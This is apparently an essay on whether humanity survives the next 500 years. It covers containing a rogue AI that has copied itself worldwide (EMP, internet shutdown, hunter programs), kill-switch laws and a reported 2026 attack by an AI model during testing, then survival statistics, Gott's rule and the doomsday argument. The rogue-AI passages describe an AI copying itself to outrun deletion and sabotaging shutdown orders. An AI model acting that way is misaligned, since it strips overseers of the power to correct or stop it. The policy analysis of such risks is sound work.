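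If a machine can copy itself, finding nearly all of its copies may not be enough to stop it. Suppose each search finds and deletes 99 per cent of them. If every surviving copy has become 100 copies by the next search, the total is back where it started. To reduce it, people would have to search more often or find a larger share each time. A very large model can't multiply freely, because each copy needs a lot of expensive hardware, but this protection weakens if computers become cheaper or capable models come to need less hardware.

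Vermeer examines three measures the United States could conceivably take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect, if a rogue AI had already spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe.

One method is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would produce high voltages in wires on the ground and could damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them while the atmosphere recovered. Buildings also weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows cut it to about a tenth, and large computing centres may be especially well shielded. Nobody could learn how well the method worked without trying it.

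The pulses would also damage power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate, which would start the nuclear war in Caves's first premise. Vermeer thinks the method may not be viable.

Another option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. Vermeer examines several ways of doing this:

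- **Routing:** The largest network operators could all stop telling other networks how to reach them. This would cut off most of the internet, but many of these operators are outside the United States.
- **Addresses:** The 12 organisations that run the servers at the top of the internet's address book could switch them off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries. Stored copies of the addresses would keep most lookups working for about a day, though, and a capable AI might not need the address book.
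- **Physical connections:** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

Any of these would disrupt banking, emergency services and the control of power and water systems. Even then, they would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every computer it had reached, and organise this without the internet.

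The last option is to fight the AI with specialised programs. Some would copy themselves and use up the computing power that the AI needs, while others would hunt it down and delete it. The hunters would have an advantage, because people could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But a program independent enough to beat a rogue AI might itself escape control. Vermeer would ideally give the self-copying programs an off switch, but notes that the rogue AI might find and use it.

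Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so he stresses planning and coordination before a crisis and, above all, preventing one. This is a serious problem for Caves, but it is limited in scope because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and plans that need lengthy coordination between countries. He also assumed an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which today's machines can't do. His paper is good evidence that people must act before an AI spreads, but it does little to show that they can't.

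RAND's exercise suggests that governments are not ready to act early either. In all four runs, players thought the American government was poorly equipped to shut down robots, vehicles and other networked machines. Many of these machines come from abroad, so the government would need help from foreign companies. The players also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug and a plan for unplugging it, but said the country had no such plan and no means of carrying one out.

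### Being willing to act

OpenAI's response to the July attack is some evidence that people will act once they recognise a danger. The company isolated the research model mainly responsible and paused some of the training of its latest models intended for release. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It says its work on safeguards caused significant costs and delays. Anthropic also paused some of its training in 2026. By September, several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

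But these pauses were a fairly easy test, because they delayed future products while customers could go on using the existing ones. It would be much harder to switch off a system that hospitals, banks and armies were using, especially if people disputed the evidence of danger.

CalMatters reports that President Donald Trump refused to slow development, citing competition with China, and called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". He has also said of dangerous robots that people will "always have something to stop them". These positions are consistent, because someone can want faster progress and still be ready to stop a machine that goes wrong. Together they are close to Caves's own view. But faster progress leaves less time to build reliable ways of stopping such a machine.

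Governments can change their minds after a scare. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch, which several of them had fiercely opposed. In September 2026, after the attacks by AI agents, he ordered state agencies to work out how to require one. This supports Caves as long as the first serious failures are small enough to learn from.

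Rivalry can prevent a shutdown that everyone would benefit from. Suppose five companies run similar systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Every company would lose 300 units in a disaster, and a company loses 5 by stopping. A company that stops alone reduces its expected loss from disaster by only about 3, so it carries on. If all five stop, each reduces that expected loss by nearly 15, far more than the 5 it loses by stopping. Countries face the same problem, and no government above them can make them all stop.

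Switching a machine off does more harm when people depend on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that if a model suddenly became unavailable, work at firms that rely on it could stop overnight. Smaller companies are at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on a single model. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that essential institutions that share the same models may all fail together. Switching those models off could cause such a failure, so the more people rely on a machine, the surer they will want to be before they switch it off.

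*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes drills in which all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes every six months. The drills would test the switches and show which services had no backup. But a company that gets through a drill might still be unable to operate without AI for five weeks.

### Laws for an emergency

Laws could help with rivalry by making every company stop together. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down some of the most powerful AI systems. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and carry out any order themselves, as the government could not do so directly. Triggers include a system sabotaging an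 instruction to shut down, and unintended conduct by a system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, and the attack lasted three. On 26 November the bill was still in committee. In September the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate emergency shutdown bill.

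In November a panel advising Governor Newsom recommended that California require AI developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could also order an immediate shutdown. The order would take effect before a court had reviewed it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The panel also recommended letting the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. The legislature would have to approve these recommendations before they became binding.

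In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) considers it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown under such proposals, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. An American order also could not by itself stop a machine in another country. ControlAI suggests an international switch. If one leader found a system catastrophically dangerous, every country would shut down systems trained with about the same amount of computing power. In all four runs of RAND's exercise, players wanted a back channel to China to be in place before a crisis.

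The AI Kill Switch Act also requires an emergency to trigger it, and one may never occur if people hand over control gradually, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe. People would then depend on the machines for survival. If they later decided that the machines were dangerous, switching them all off could cause a famine.

Caves could answer that some people would survive even such a famine, for the same reasons that some would survive a nuclear war. People certain that the alternative was extinction should therefore be willing to switch everything off. But they would probably have to decide before they were certain, and those most dependent on the machines would have the most to lose if the alarm was false.

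### Having to succeed every time

Caves's conclusion covers 500 years, in which people may have to switch off dangerous machines many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that all *n* attempts succeed is *s*<sup>*n*</sup>. For example, if each attempt has a 99% chance of success, the chance that 50 attempts all succeed is only about 61%.

| Chance that one shutdown works | Needed 10 times | Needed 50 times | Needed 200 times |
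|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

The attempts would probably not be independent, which could help Caves. Suppose people have a 99 per cent chance of finding a method that always works, and otherwise end up with one that always fails. Any single shutdown still has a 99 per cent chance of working, but now there is also a 99 per cent chance that all 50 work. People could also learn from early failures and improve their methods.

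But the machines would improve too. Suppose the chance that a shutdown fails starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles after every ten shutdowns. The chance that all 50 succeed is then about 73 per cent, and the last ten account for about half of the total risk. So a good record against early machines would not show that people were safe from later ones.

Humanity might survive a failed shutdown, because the machine might be unable to cause extinction or people might stop it at a second attempt. If shutdowns worked 99 per cent of the time and one failure in ten led to extinction, each occasion that called for a shutdown would carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction. Over 50 independent occasions, the total risk would be about 5 per cent.

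The unplugging argument is strong for the machines of 2026, because people control the data centres and the machines can't maintain themselves. For it to hold for five centuries, people would have to keep that control, or detect and stop dangerous machines before they spread. They would also need a way to get rival companies and countries to stop at the same time, and enough backup systems that a shutdown on a false alarm wouldn't do serious harm. If people had to stop dangerous machines 50 times, the risk of extinction each time would have to average no more than about 1 in 5,000 to keep the total below 1 per cent.

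## What humanity's survival so far can tell us

*Homo sapiens* has lasted for at least 200,000 years. That record is good evidence about natural risk, the risk from causes that humans did not create. Several writers have also used it to forecast extinction from all causes, and their estimates of humanity's chance of surviving the next 500 years range from almost certain to little better than even.

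### An upper limit on natural risk

Nobody can count how often *Homo sapiens* dies out, and adding up the known natural hazards would miss the unknown ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, get round both problems by working out which levels of risk fit the fact that we are still here. They assume that natural causes give humanity the same small probability μ of dying out each year. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then

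e<sup>−μ*t*</sup>

If μ, the annual risk of extinction, were 1 in 10,000, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e<sup>−20</sup>, or about 1 in 500 million. If μ were 1 in a million, the chance would be 82 per cent. Our survival is therefore overwhelming evidence for the lower risk over the higher one.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give two upper limits on the annual risk of extinction. At a risk of 1 in 14,000, surviving for 200,000 years would be a million times less probable than with hardly any risk, so they are almost certain that the true risk is lower. At 1 in 87,000, surviving that long would be ten times less probable, so they say only that the true risk is likely to be lower. How likely depends on what a person believed beforehand. Someone who began with even odds between 1 in 87,000 and hardly any risk would end up at 10 to 1 against the higher figure.

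Both limits fall if the record starts earlier. The last two columns of the table convert them into the chance of surviving 500 years of natural risk.

| Start of the record | Years | Annual risk almost certainly below | Annual risk probably below | 500-year survival almost certainly above | 500-year survival probably above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 96.5% | 99.4% |
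| Similar fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 97.8% | 99.6% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts the whole genus as one survivor. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, some probably because of our ancestors. Rodriguez's high estimate of the chance of recovery relies on this row's figure of 1 in 870,000.

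Even the top row supports Caves's unstated fourth premise, that no other threat is large. Our ancestors faced threats from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, and from any natural dangers that nobody has yet identified. Together these add less than 4 per cent to the risk of extinction over 500 years, and probably less than 1 per cent. People are also far more numerous and widespread than they were for most of those 200,000 years, which should make natural disasters easier to survive.

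### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Humanity's long record of survival might reflect luck rather than safety, because no species can observe its own extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that even if some cosmic disaster typically sterilised planets every 10,000 years, everyone who wondered about the risk would be living on a planet that had been lucky so far.

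Tegmark and Bostrom found evidence that avoids this problem for disasters that destroy all life on a planet. If such disasters were common, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculate that these disasters strike a given planet at most about once in a billion years, which makes the risk over 500 years less than 1 in a million. But their method doesn't cover a disaster that kills every human and leaves other life alive.

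Snyder-Beattie and colleagues address that case by modelling how long a species takes to produce observers who can date their own fossils. In their simplest model, this has the same probability of happening each year. Suppose it takes a million years on average, but the annual risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000. Nearly every species would die out first, and the few that produced observers would have done so unusually fast, after about 1,000 years on average. Our own history is much longer than that, so it is still good evidence against so high a risk. In this model, correcting for the bias raises the stricter limit from 1 in 14,000 to at most about 1 in 12,000, which leaves a 96 per cent chance of surviving 500 years.

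The correction could be much larger if observers always took a similarly long time to appear. If no species could develop science in under 200,000 years, every scientist's species would have survived at least that long, however high the risk of extinction had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a rigid timetable is implausible. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

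That evidence concerns only one early step towards science, and the fact that farming began independently in different places after the last ice age suggests that climate may have partly determined the timing. But observers would have to be extremely unlikely to appear early for this to undermine the limit. In one version of the model, observers appear only after 16 chance steps, and a 200,000-year survival record would be typical even if the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000. In that version, the chance of observers appearing within the first 100,000 years is less than 0.02 per cent.

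Other species provide a check that depends less on our own luck. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is equivalent to an annual risk of about 1 in 560,000 per species. In the fossil record, the median species of hominin (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 620,000 years. Volcanoes come closest to exceeding the limit, since by one estimate an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material occurs every 17,000 years, but such eruptions don't usually cause human extinction. The most severe of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

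### Dangers too new for the record

The limit applies only to risks that have not increased. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival came almost entirely before nuclear weapons existed, so they are no evidence that it can survive 500 years with them.

The same calculation gives very little reassurance when it starts in 1945. Eighty-one years of survival make an annual risk above about 1 in 35 unlikely, by the looser of the two standards. But at a risk of 1 in 35, the chance of lasting another 500 years would be less than one in a million, so the record since 1945 is compatible with almost any forecast.

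The extinction risk from new dangers can easily exceed the limit on natural risk. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if he was right, and 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would kill everyone, the risk of extinction in 1962 was more than four times their stricter limit.

The limit still helps a little with dangers that are partly natural, such as a new disease that spreads by air travel. Anyone who thinks natural diseases now have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in a given year must also think modern conditions have made them at least 14 times as dangerous as before.

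### Gott's rule

Gott's rule ignores causes, so if it works at all it should apply to new dangers as well as old ones. He thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that he had arrived at a random point in its history. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50 per cent chance of lasting another two and two-thirds to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

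Suppose something lasts for a total time *T*, and you come across it at a random moment. The fraction *X* of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its past is *XT* and its future is (1 − *X*)*T*, so its future is at least *Y* times as long as its past if

1 − *X* ≥ *YX*, which means *X* ≤ 1/(1 + *Y*)

The probability of this is

P(future ≥ *Y* × past) = 1/(1 + *Y*)

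Gott's argument gives an even chance that humanity's future will be at least as long as its past. For a 95 per cent range, Gott leaves out 2.5 per cent at each end, which puts the future between 1/39 and 39 times the length of the past. Caves reports that Gott took *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old and predicted that it would last at least another 5,100 years and at most another 7.8 million.

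Five hundred years is 0.0025 times 200,000 years. With *Y* = 0.0025, the chance that humanity lasts that long is 1/1.0025, or 99.75 per cent.

### Why Caves rejects the rule

This result would support the good odds Caves claims, but he argued against the rule in 2000 and again in 2008. He accepts that it holds for something ongoing when you don't know its age. About half of all living dogs are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't mean a 12-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. Once you know the dog's age, the estimate should use what you know about how long dogs live.

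In Bayesian terms, you start with a probability *Q*(*t*) that a thing of this kind lasts at least a time *t*. When you learn that it has already lasted for a time *a*, you discard all the shorter lifetimes and keep the others in the same proportions. The chance that its future is at least *Y* times its past is then

*Q*((1 + *Y*)*a*)/*Q*(*a*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 6 in 10 dogs live to ten and 6 in 10,000 live to twenty. A ten-year-old dog then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doubling its age, but Gott's rule puts that chance at 1 in 2.

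Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its current age. By Gott's own rule, he could expect to win $3,000 overall. Gott replied that he didn't do bets, and that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

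The rule does give correct predictions from a known age if *Q*(*t*) is proportional to 1/*t*. Caves shows that this is the right starting point for someone who can't identify any time scale on which the thing might end. The annual risk of such a thing ending is always one divided by its age in years. For humanity, that risk would be 1 in 200,000 this year, and the invention of nuclear weapons would not have changed it.

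But we do know some relevant time scales. Mammal extinction rates suggest that a typical species lasts between half a million and a few million years, while people can develop a new kind of weapon within a decade. Caves concluded in 2000 that our survival probably "depends on what we do now and in the future". His 2016 answer fits this conclusion because he argued from particular threats, not from the age of the species, so he can't use humanity's long record to support his answer if one of his premises fails.

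Caves's criticism doesn't affect the limit on natural risk. Suppose someone is unsure whether the annual natural risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Their *Q*(*t*) is a mixture of the two, and nearly all the lifetimes in it that exceed 200,000 years come from the lower risk. If they discard the shorter lifetimes, as he recommends, they will be almost sure that the natural risk is low.

### The doomsday argument

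The cosmologist Brandon Carter discovered the doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and Leslie became its main champion. It starts from our place in the order of human births. Leslie estimates that about one in ten of the people who have ever lived are alive today. If humanity dies out soon, our position will have been fairly ordinary. If it survives for millions of years and settles the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one in ten million of all humans will have lived when we did. Leslie thinks we should be reluctant to believe we are so exceptional when an early end would make us ordinary.

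Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, present the doomsday argument as a Bayesian update. Suppose the total number of humans who ever live will be *N* if our future is short and *R* times *N* if it is long. If you can regard yourself as a random human, you are certain to be among the first *N* if the future is short, but have only a 1 in *R* chance if it is long. Learning that you are among the first *N* therefore multiplies the odds of a short future by *R*.

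For example, suppose humanity will have either 200 billion members in total or 20 trillion, and that after studying the threats you give the smaller total a probability of 5 per cent, or odds of 5 to 95. You then consider that you are among the first 200 billion. Because 20 trillion is 100 times 200 billion, the odds become 500 to 95, and the probability of an early end rises from 5 to 84 per cent.

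The London Review of Books called this an a priori argument, and the update does use very little information. It would work equally well whether people feared war or asteroids.

The argument counts against very long futures, not specifically against surviving another five centuries. If births continue at today's rate and humanity dies out in 500 years, the total number of births will be only about 1.6 times what it would be if everyone died now, so our place in the order of births would be nearly as ordinary in either case. The argument raises the probability of extinction within 500 years only because it lowers the probability of futures lasting many thousands of years.

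### Births instead of years

Gott's rule gives a very different result when applied to births instead of years. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 117 billion people had been born by 2022. Women now have about 140 million babies a year, and at that rate another 70 billion people would be born in 500 years. *Y* is 70/117, or about 0.6, which gives humanity a chance of about 63 per cent of lasting another 500 years.

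The results differ because the population has grown so much. By PRB's figures, only about 8 per cent of all human births occurred in the first 95 per cent of the species' history. One more year adds 1 part in 200,000 to humanity's age, but 1 part in 840 to the total number of births. The table shows the results of Gott's rule for several ways of counting.

| What is counted | So far | Next 500 years | Chance of lasting 500 years |
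|---|---|---|---|
| Years of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 500 | 99.75% |
| Births, at today's rate | 117 billion | 70 billion | 63% |
| Births, at half today's rate | 117 billion | 35 billion | 77% |
| Births, at ten times today's rate | 117 billion | 700 billion | 14% |
| Years since 1945 | 81 | 500 | 14% |

In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) derives the same rule for births in a different way. Starting from about 100 billion births so far, and allowing for an error of up to a factor of three, he estimates the risk of extinction at about 0.2 per cent a year. That gives humanity a 13 per cent chance of dying out before the end of this century and an even chance of lasting another 700 years.

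All these forecasts estimate how many people are still to be born. If people have fewer children, the same number of births takes longer, so the rule predicts that humanity will last longer. Simpson accepts this and calls it an optimistic interpretation of the argument. The count of births so far is also uncertain, because PRB has no population data for more than 99 per cent of human history. PRB thinks its total may be too low, which would make the forecast too pessimistic.

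### Leslie's estimates

In February 1996 Leslie wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, and had raised it to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument. He gave no calculation. The increase multiplies the odds of extinction by about 13.

If humanity died out about halfway through the five centuries, roughly 152 billion people would have lived. If it lasted another 13,000 years or so at today's birth rate, the total would be thirteen times as large, which would produce that factor. Someone who thought the alternative to an early end was another million years would have to multiply the odds of an early end by more than 900, raising its probability from 5 to 98 per cent. Leslie therefore applied the argument much less strongly than he could have.

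In his book, published the next month, Leslie put the chance of survival at perhaps as high as 70 per cent, 10 points higher than in the article. Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer who reviewed it for Times Higher Education, complained that Leslie told readers what he felt inclined to say instead of combining the separate risks by standard actuarial methods. The criticism is fair, given that the book goes through the dangers in such detail. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) was a little more hopeful again, writing that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the five centuries despite Carter's argument. His figures are best read as the rough judgements of one well-informed person.

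### Random members of which group?

The doomsday argument requires us to treat ourselves as random members of some group, which philosophers call the reference class. This group might be *Homo sapiens*, the whole genus *Homo*, or everyone who understands probability, and each choice gives a different forecast.

Simpson thinks this is harmless. A Scot could reasonably estimate how many Scots were born farther north than they were from how many were born farther south, and could do the same for Europeans. The two answers differ because they are about different groups. He adds that the group must not be chosen with hindsight. Few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons, but that is because the invention is recent, so the small number is no reason to expect an early end. This condition rules out the last row of the table.

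It doesn't obviously settle the choice between years and births, since both cover the whole species and neither depends on a recent landmark. A defender of births can answer that people, unlike years, make observations, and that a random human is more likely to be born in a crowded century than in an empty one. If this is right, the rule is better applied to births, which gives 63 per cent, than to years, which gives 99.75 per cent. But the argument still depends on the assumption that we can regard ourselves as random humans.

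Simpson defends that assumption with everyday examples. If you don't know your blood type, you expect it to be a common one, which means treating yourself as a typical person. The comparison is less helpful than it seems, because we know which blood types are common from testing many people, and we have no similar count of future people.

Another objection is that the same reasoning would have misled early humans. Someone alive in 8000 BC, after about 9 billion births, would have given humanity only an 8 per cent chance of reaching today's 117 billion. Simpson replies that a forecast made with 92 per cent confidence should fail for about 8 per cent of the people who make it, and that those people will be the earliest. This is correct, but it doesn't help us find out whether we are among them.

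### Whether our existence is evidence

The best-known reply to the doomsday argument is the self-indication assumption, under which we should reason as if we had been picked at random from all the people who might have existed. Our existence is then evidence that many people exist.

In the example above, a humanity of 20 trillion offers 100 times as many chances to exist as one of 200 billion. Finding that you exist therefore changes the odds of an early end from 5 to 95 to 5 to 9,500. Learning that you are among the first 200 billion multiplies those odds by 100, which brings them back to 5 to 95, so the doomsday argument has no effect.

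Caves's correction to Gott's rule has the same form. If you look for something at a random time and find it in progress, it is probably one of the longer-lasting things of its kind, and learning its age cancels that effect exactly. But a tourist in Berlin could have arrived before the Wall went up or after it fell, whereas nobody could have found that they did not exist. Philosophers disagree about whether existence can count as evidence in the same way, and Gerig and colleagues report disagreeing about it among themselves.

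The assumption also has a strange consequence for someone who starts out thinking that every order of magnitude for the size of humanity, up to 10<sup>100</sup> people, is equally likely. Simpson points out that merely by existing, they should become 99 per cent sure that the number is between 10<sup>98</sup> and 10<sup>100</sup>. He also argues that the assumption does not justify a more hopeful forecast for humanity if there are other civilisations, since many small civilisations can contain as many observers as a few enormous ones. We are early members of our civilisation, and early members make up a larger share of small civilisations. His forecast is therefore the same with or without the assumption, although this depends on how he models the sizes of civilisations.

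Gerig and colleagues reach a milder result for a universe with many civilisations. They assume that the fraction of civilisations that become long-lived is equally likely to take any value, and that long-lived civilisations have a million times as many members as the others. Our chance of belonging to a long-lived civilisation is then about 7 per cent, whereas the traditional argument, starting from even odds, puts it at 1 in a million. If civilisations must survive two independent threats, our chance falls to about 1 per cent. But a civilisation counts as long-lived here only if it grows enormously, perhaps by settling the galaxy. A humanity that stayed on Earth for another 10,000 years would not qualify, yet it would easily outlast the 500 years that Caves was asked about.

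Even someone who accepts the doomsday argument must first estimate the threats. Multiplying the odds of extinction by 13, as Leslie in effect did, raises a 5 per cent risk to 40 per cent, but raises a risk of 1 in 1,000 to just over 1 per cent. If Caves is right about war, ecological disaster and machines, he could accept the argument with that multiplier and still consider humanity's chances of survival good.

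## From yearly risk to a chance of lasting five centuries

Small yearly risks build up over five centuries. If the annual risk of extinction is always *r*, humanity's chance of surviving 500 years is

(1 − *r*)<sup>500</sup>

because people have to get through each of the 500 years in turn. A 90 per cent chance of survival requires an annual risk below about 0.021 per cent, or 1 in 4,700. At about 0.14 per cent, or 1 in 700, the chance falls to one half. The record since 1945 is too short to tell these two risks apart. Natural causes probably contribute less than 1 in 87,000 a year, so most of either risk would have to come from things people do.

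### Published estimates

The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Its leader, the economist Nicholas Stern, needed this figure because he gave benefits to future people the same weight as benefits to the living, reduced only by the chance that nobody would be alive to receive them. Aird (2020) left the figure out when compiling a database of existential risk estimates, because the review did not mean it as an estimate. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) does count it, as an opinion given without clear reasoning.

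The table compares it with estimates from Aird's database and from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's superforecasters had a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The 500-year figures in the last column are calculations that assume each risk continues at the same rate, not predictions by the people who gave the estimates.

| Source | Year | Risk | Of what | Method | Chance of lasting 500 years |
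|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 2006 | 0.1% a year | Extinction | Assumption in an economic calculation | 61% |
| Oxford conference | 2008 | 19% by 2100 | Extinction | Median of a survey of participants | 32% |
| Wells | 2009 | 0.3–0.4% a year | Extinction | Starts from a doomsday-style argument | 13–22% |
| Metaculus | 2019 | 1% (median) or 8% (mean) by 2100 | Nobody left alive | Forecasts on a public website | 94% or 60% |
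| Ord | 2020 | 1 in 6 by 2120 | Existential catastrophe | One person's judgement | 40% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 1% by 2100 | Extinction | Median after months of discussion | 94% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 6% by 2100 | Extinction | Median after months of discussion | 67% |

Ord's figure covers more than extinction, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower. The table leaves out Martin Rees's well-known odds from 2003 because they are for the survival of our present civilisation, which the species could easily outlive. Rees thought that civilisation had no better than an even chance of lasting until 2100.

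The estimate in the Metaculus row depends heavily on how people combine the forecasts. Half of the forecasters put the risk at 1 per cent or less, but a minority gave much higher figures and pulled the mean up to 8 per cent. The median doesn't reflect how high that minority's figures are, but a few careless answers can change the mean a lot.

Two forecasts from 2025 give dates instead of probabilities. The science writer Henry Gee expects extinction within 10,000 years. If extinction were equally likely at any time in that period, humanity would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving the next 500 years. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculate that the last people could die in 2394 if births keep falling as they have recently.

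### If the risk falls or rises

Ord would reject the 40 per cent chance of avoiding existential catastrophe that comes from applying his 1 in 6 risk to each of the five centuries. Aird also records Ord's estimate that humanity has about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for five centuries can't be lower than the chance of avoiding it for ever, so Ord's estimate implies that it is at least about 50 per cent. Ord thinks the present danger will last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either learn to control its new powers or succumb to them.

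If the risk starts at 1 in 6 and halves every century, the chance of surviving five centuries is 71 per cent. But Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so soon, and it could rise. If it starts at 1 per cent and doubles every century, the chance of surviving is 72 per cent. Two people who disagree by a factor of 17 about this century's risk can therefore give nearly the same answer to the magazine's question.

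Some evidence supports the economic argument that richer societies spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports that rich countries devote a growing share of spending and research to health, and that the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But preventing extinction, unlike buying medical care, protects everyone and not just those who pay for it, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others.

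In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had increased the risk of nuclear war since he wrote his book. He saw both good and bad changes elsewhere. The COVID-19 pandemic exposed weak institutions but also sped up vaccine development.

A survey after the tournament is one of the few sources with estimates beyond 2100. Participants assumed that cheap AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, and estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 and by 2200. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, the superforecasters' medians were 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200, and the experts' were 6 and 7 per cent. The experts therefore expected most of the risk up to 2200 to fall before 2100. If the risk per century after 2200 stayed at the level implied by each group's medians for 2100 to 2200,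 the chance of lasting 500 years would be 91 per cent on the superforecasters' figures and 90 per cent on the experts', so the sixfold disagreement about 2100 would nearly disappear. Only 23 experts answered, so a few different answers could have changed their result.

### Not knowing the rate

People who are unsure of the annual risk will underestimate the chance of survival if they put their average guess into the formula. For example, someone might think the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 0.3 per cent. The chance of surviving 500 years is 95 per cent in the first case and 22 per cent in the second, so the overall chance is 59 per cent. Using the average risk of 0.155 per cent would give 46 per cent.

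Using the average annual risk gives too low a chance of survival, because long survival is evidence of low risk. If humanity lasted the 500 years, it would probably have faced the lower risk all along. Its estimate of the annual risk would have fallen from 0.155 to about 0.065 per cent, even though the real risk had not changed.

This makes a large difference to estimates like Ord's. A risk of 1 in 6 this century could mean a one in three chance that every century carries a 1 in 2 risk of catastrophe, and a two in three chance that there is no risk at all. The chance of five safe centuries would then be 68 per cent instead of 40. This higher figure depends on the level of risk staying the same from century to century. If it were set at random each century, with the same odds, the chance would again be 40 per cent.

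Uncertainty about the annual risk supports pessimists more than it supports Caves. A person who is sure that the risk is 0.001 per cent gives humanity a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving five centuries. If they admit a 10 per cent chance that the risk is really 0.3 per cent, their answer drops to 92 per cent. Most of the 8 per cent chance of extinction then comes from the possibility that their argument is mistaken.

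### The threats that Caves omits

The table lists Ord's estimates for particular threats alongside the superforecasters' medians, to test Caves's fourth premise, that no other threat is large. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe by 2120, while the superforecasters' are for extinction by 2100.

| Threat | Ord | Superforecasters | Does Caves discuss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 10% | 0.38% | Yes |
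| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | No |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 3.3% | – | No |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 2% | – | No |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | Yes |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | Yes |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | No |
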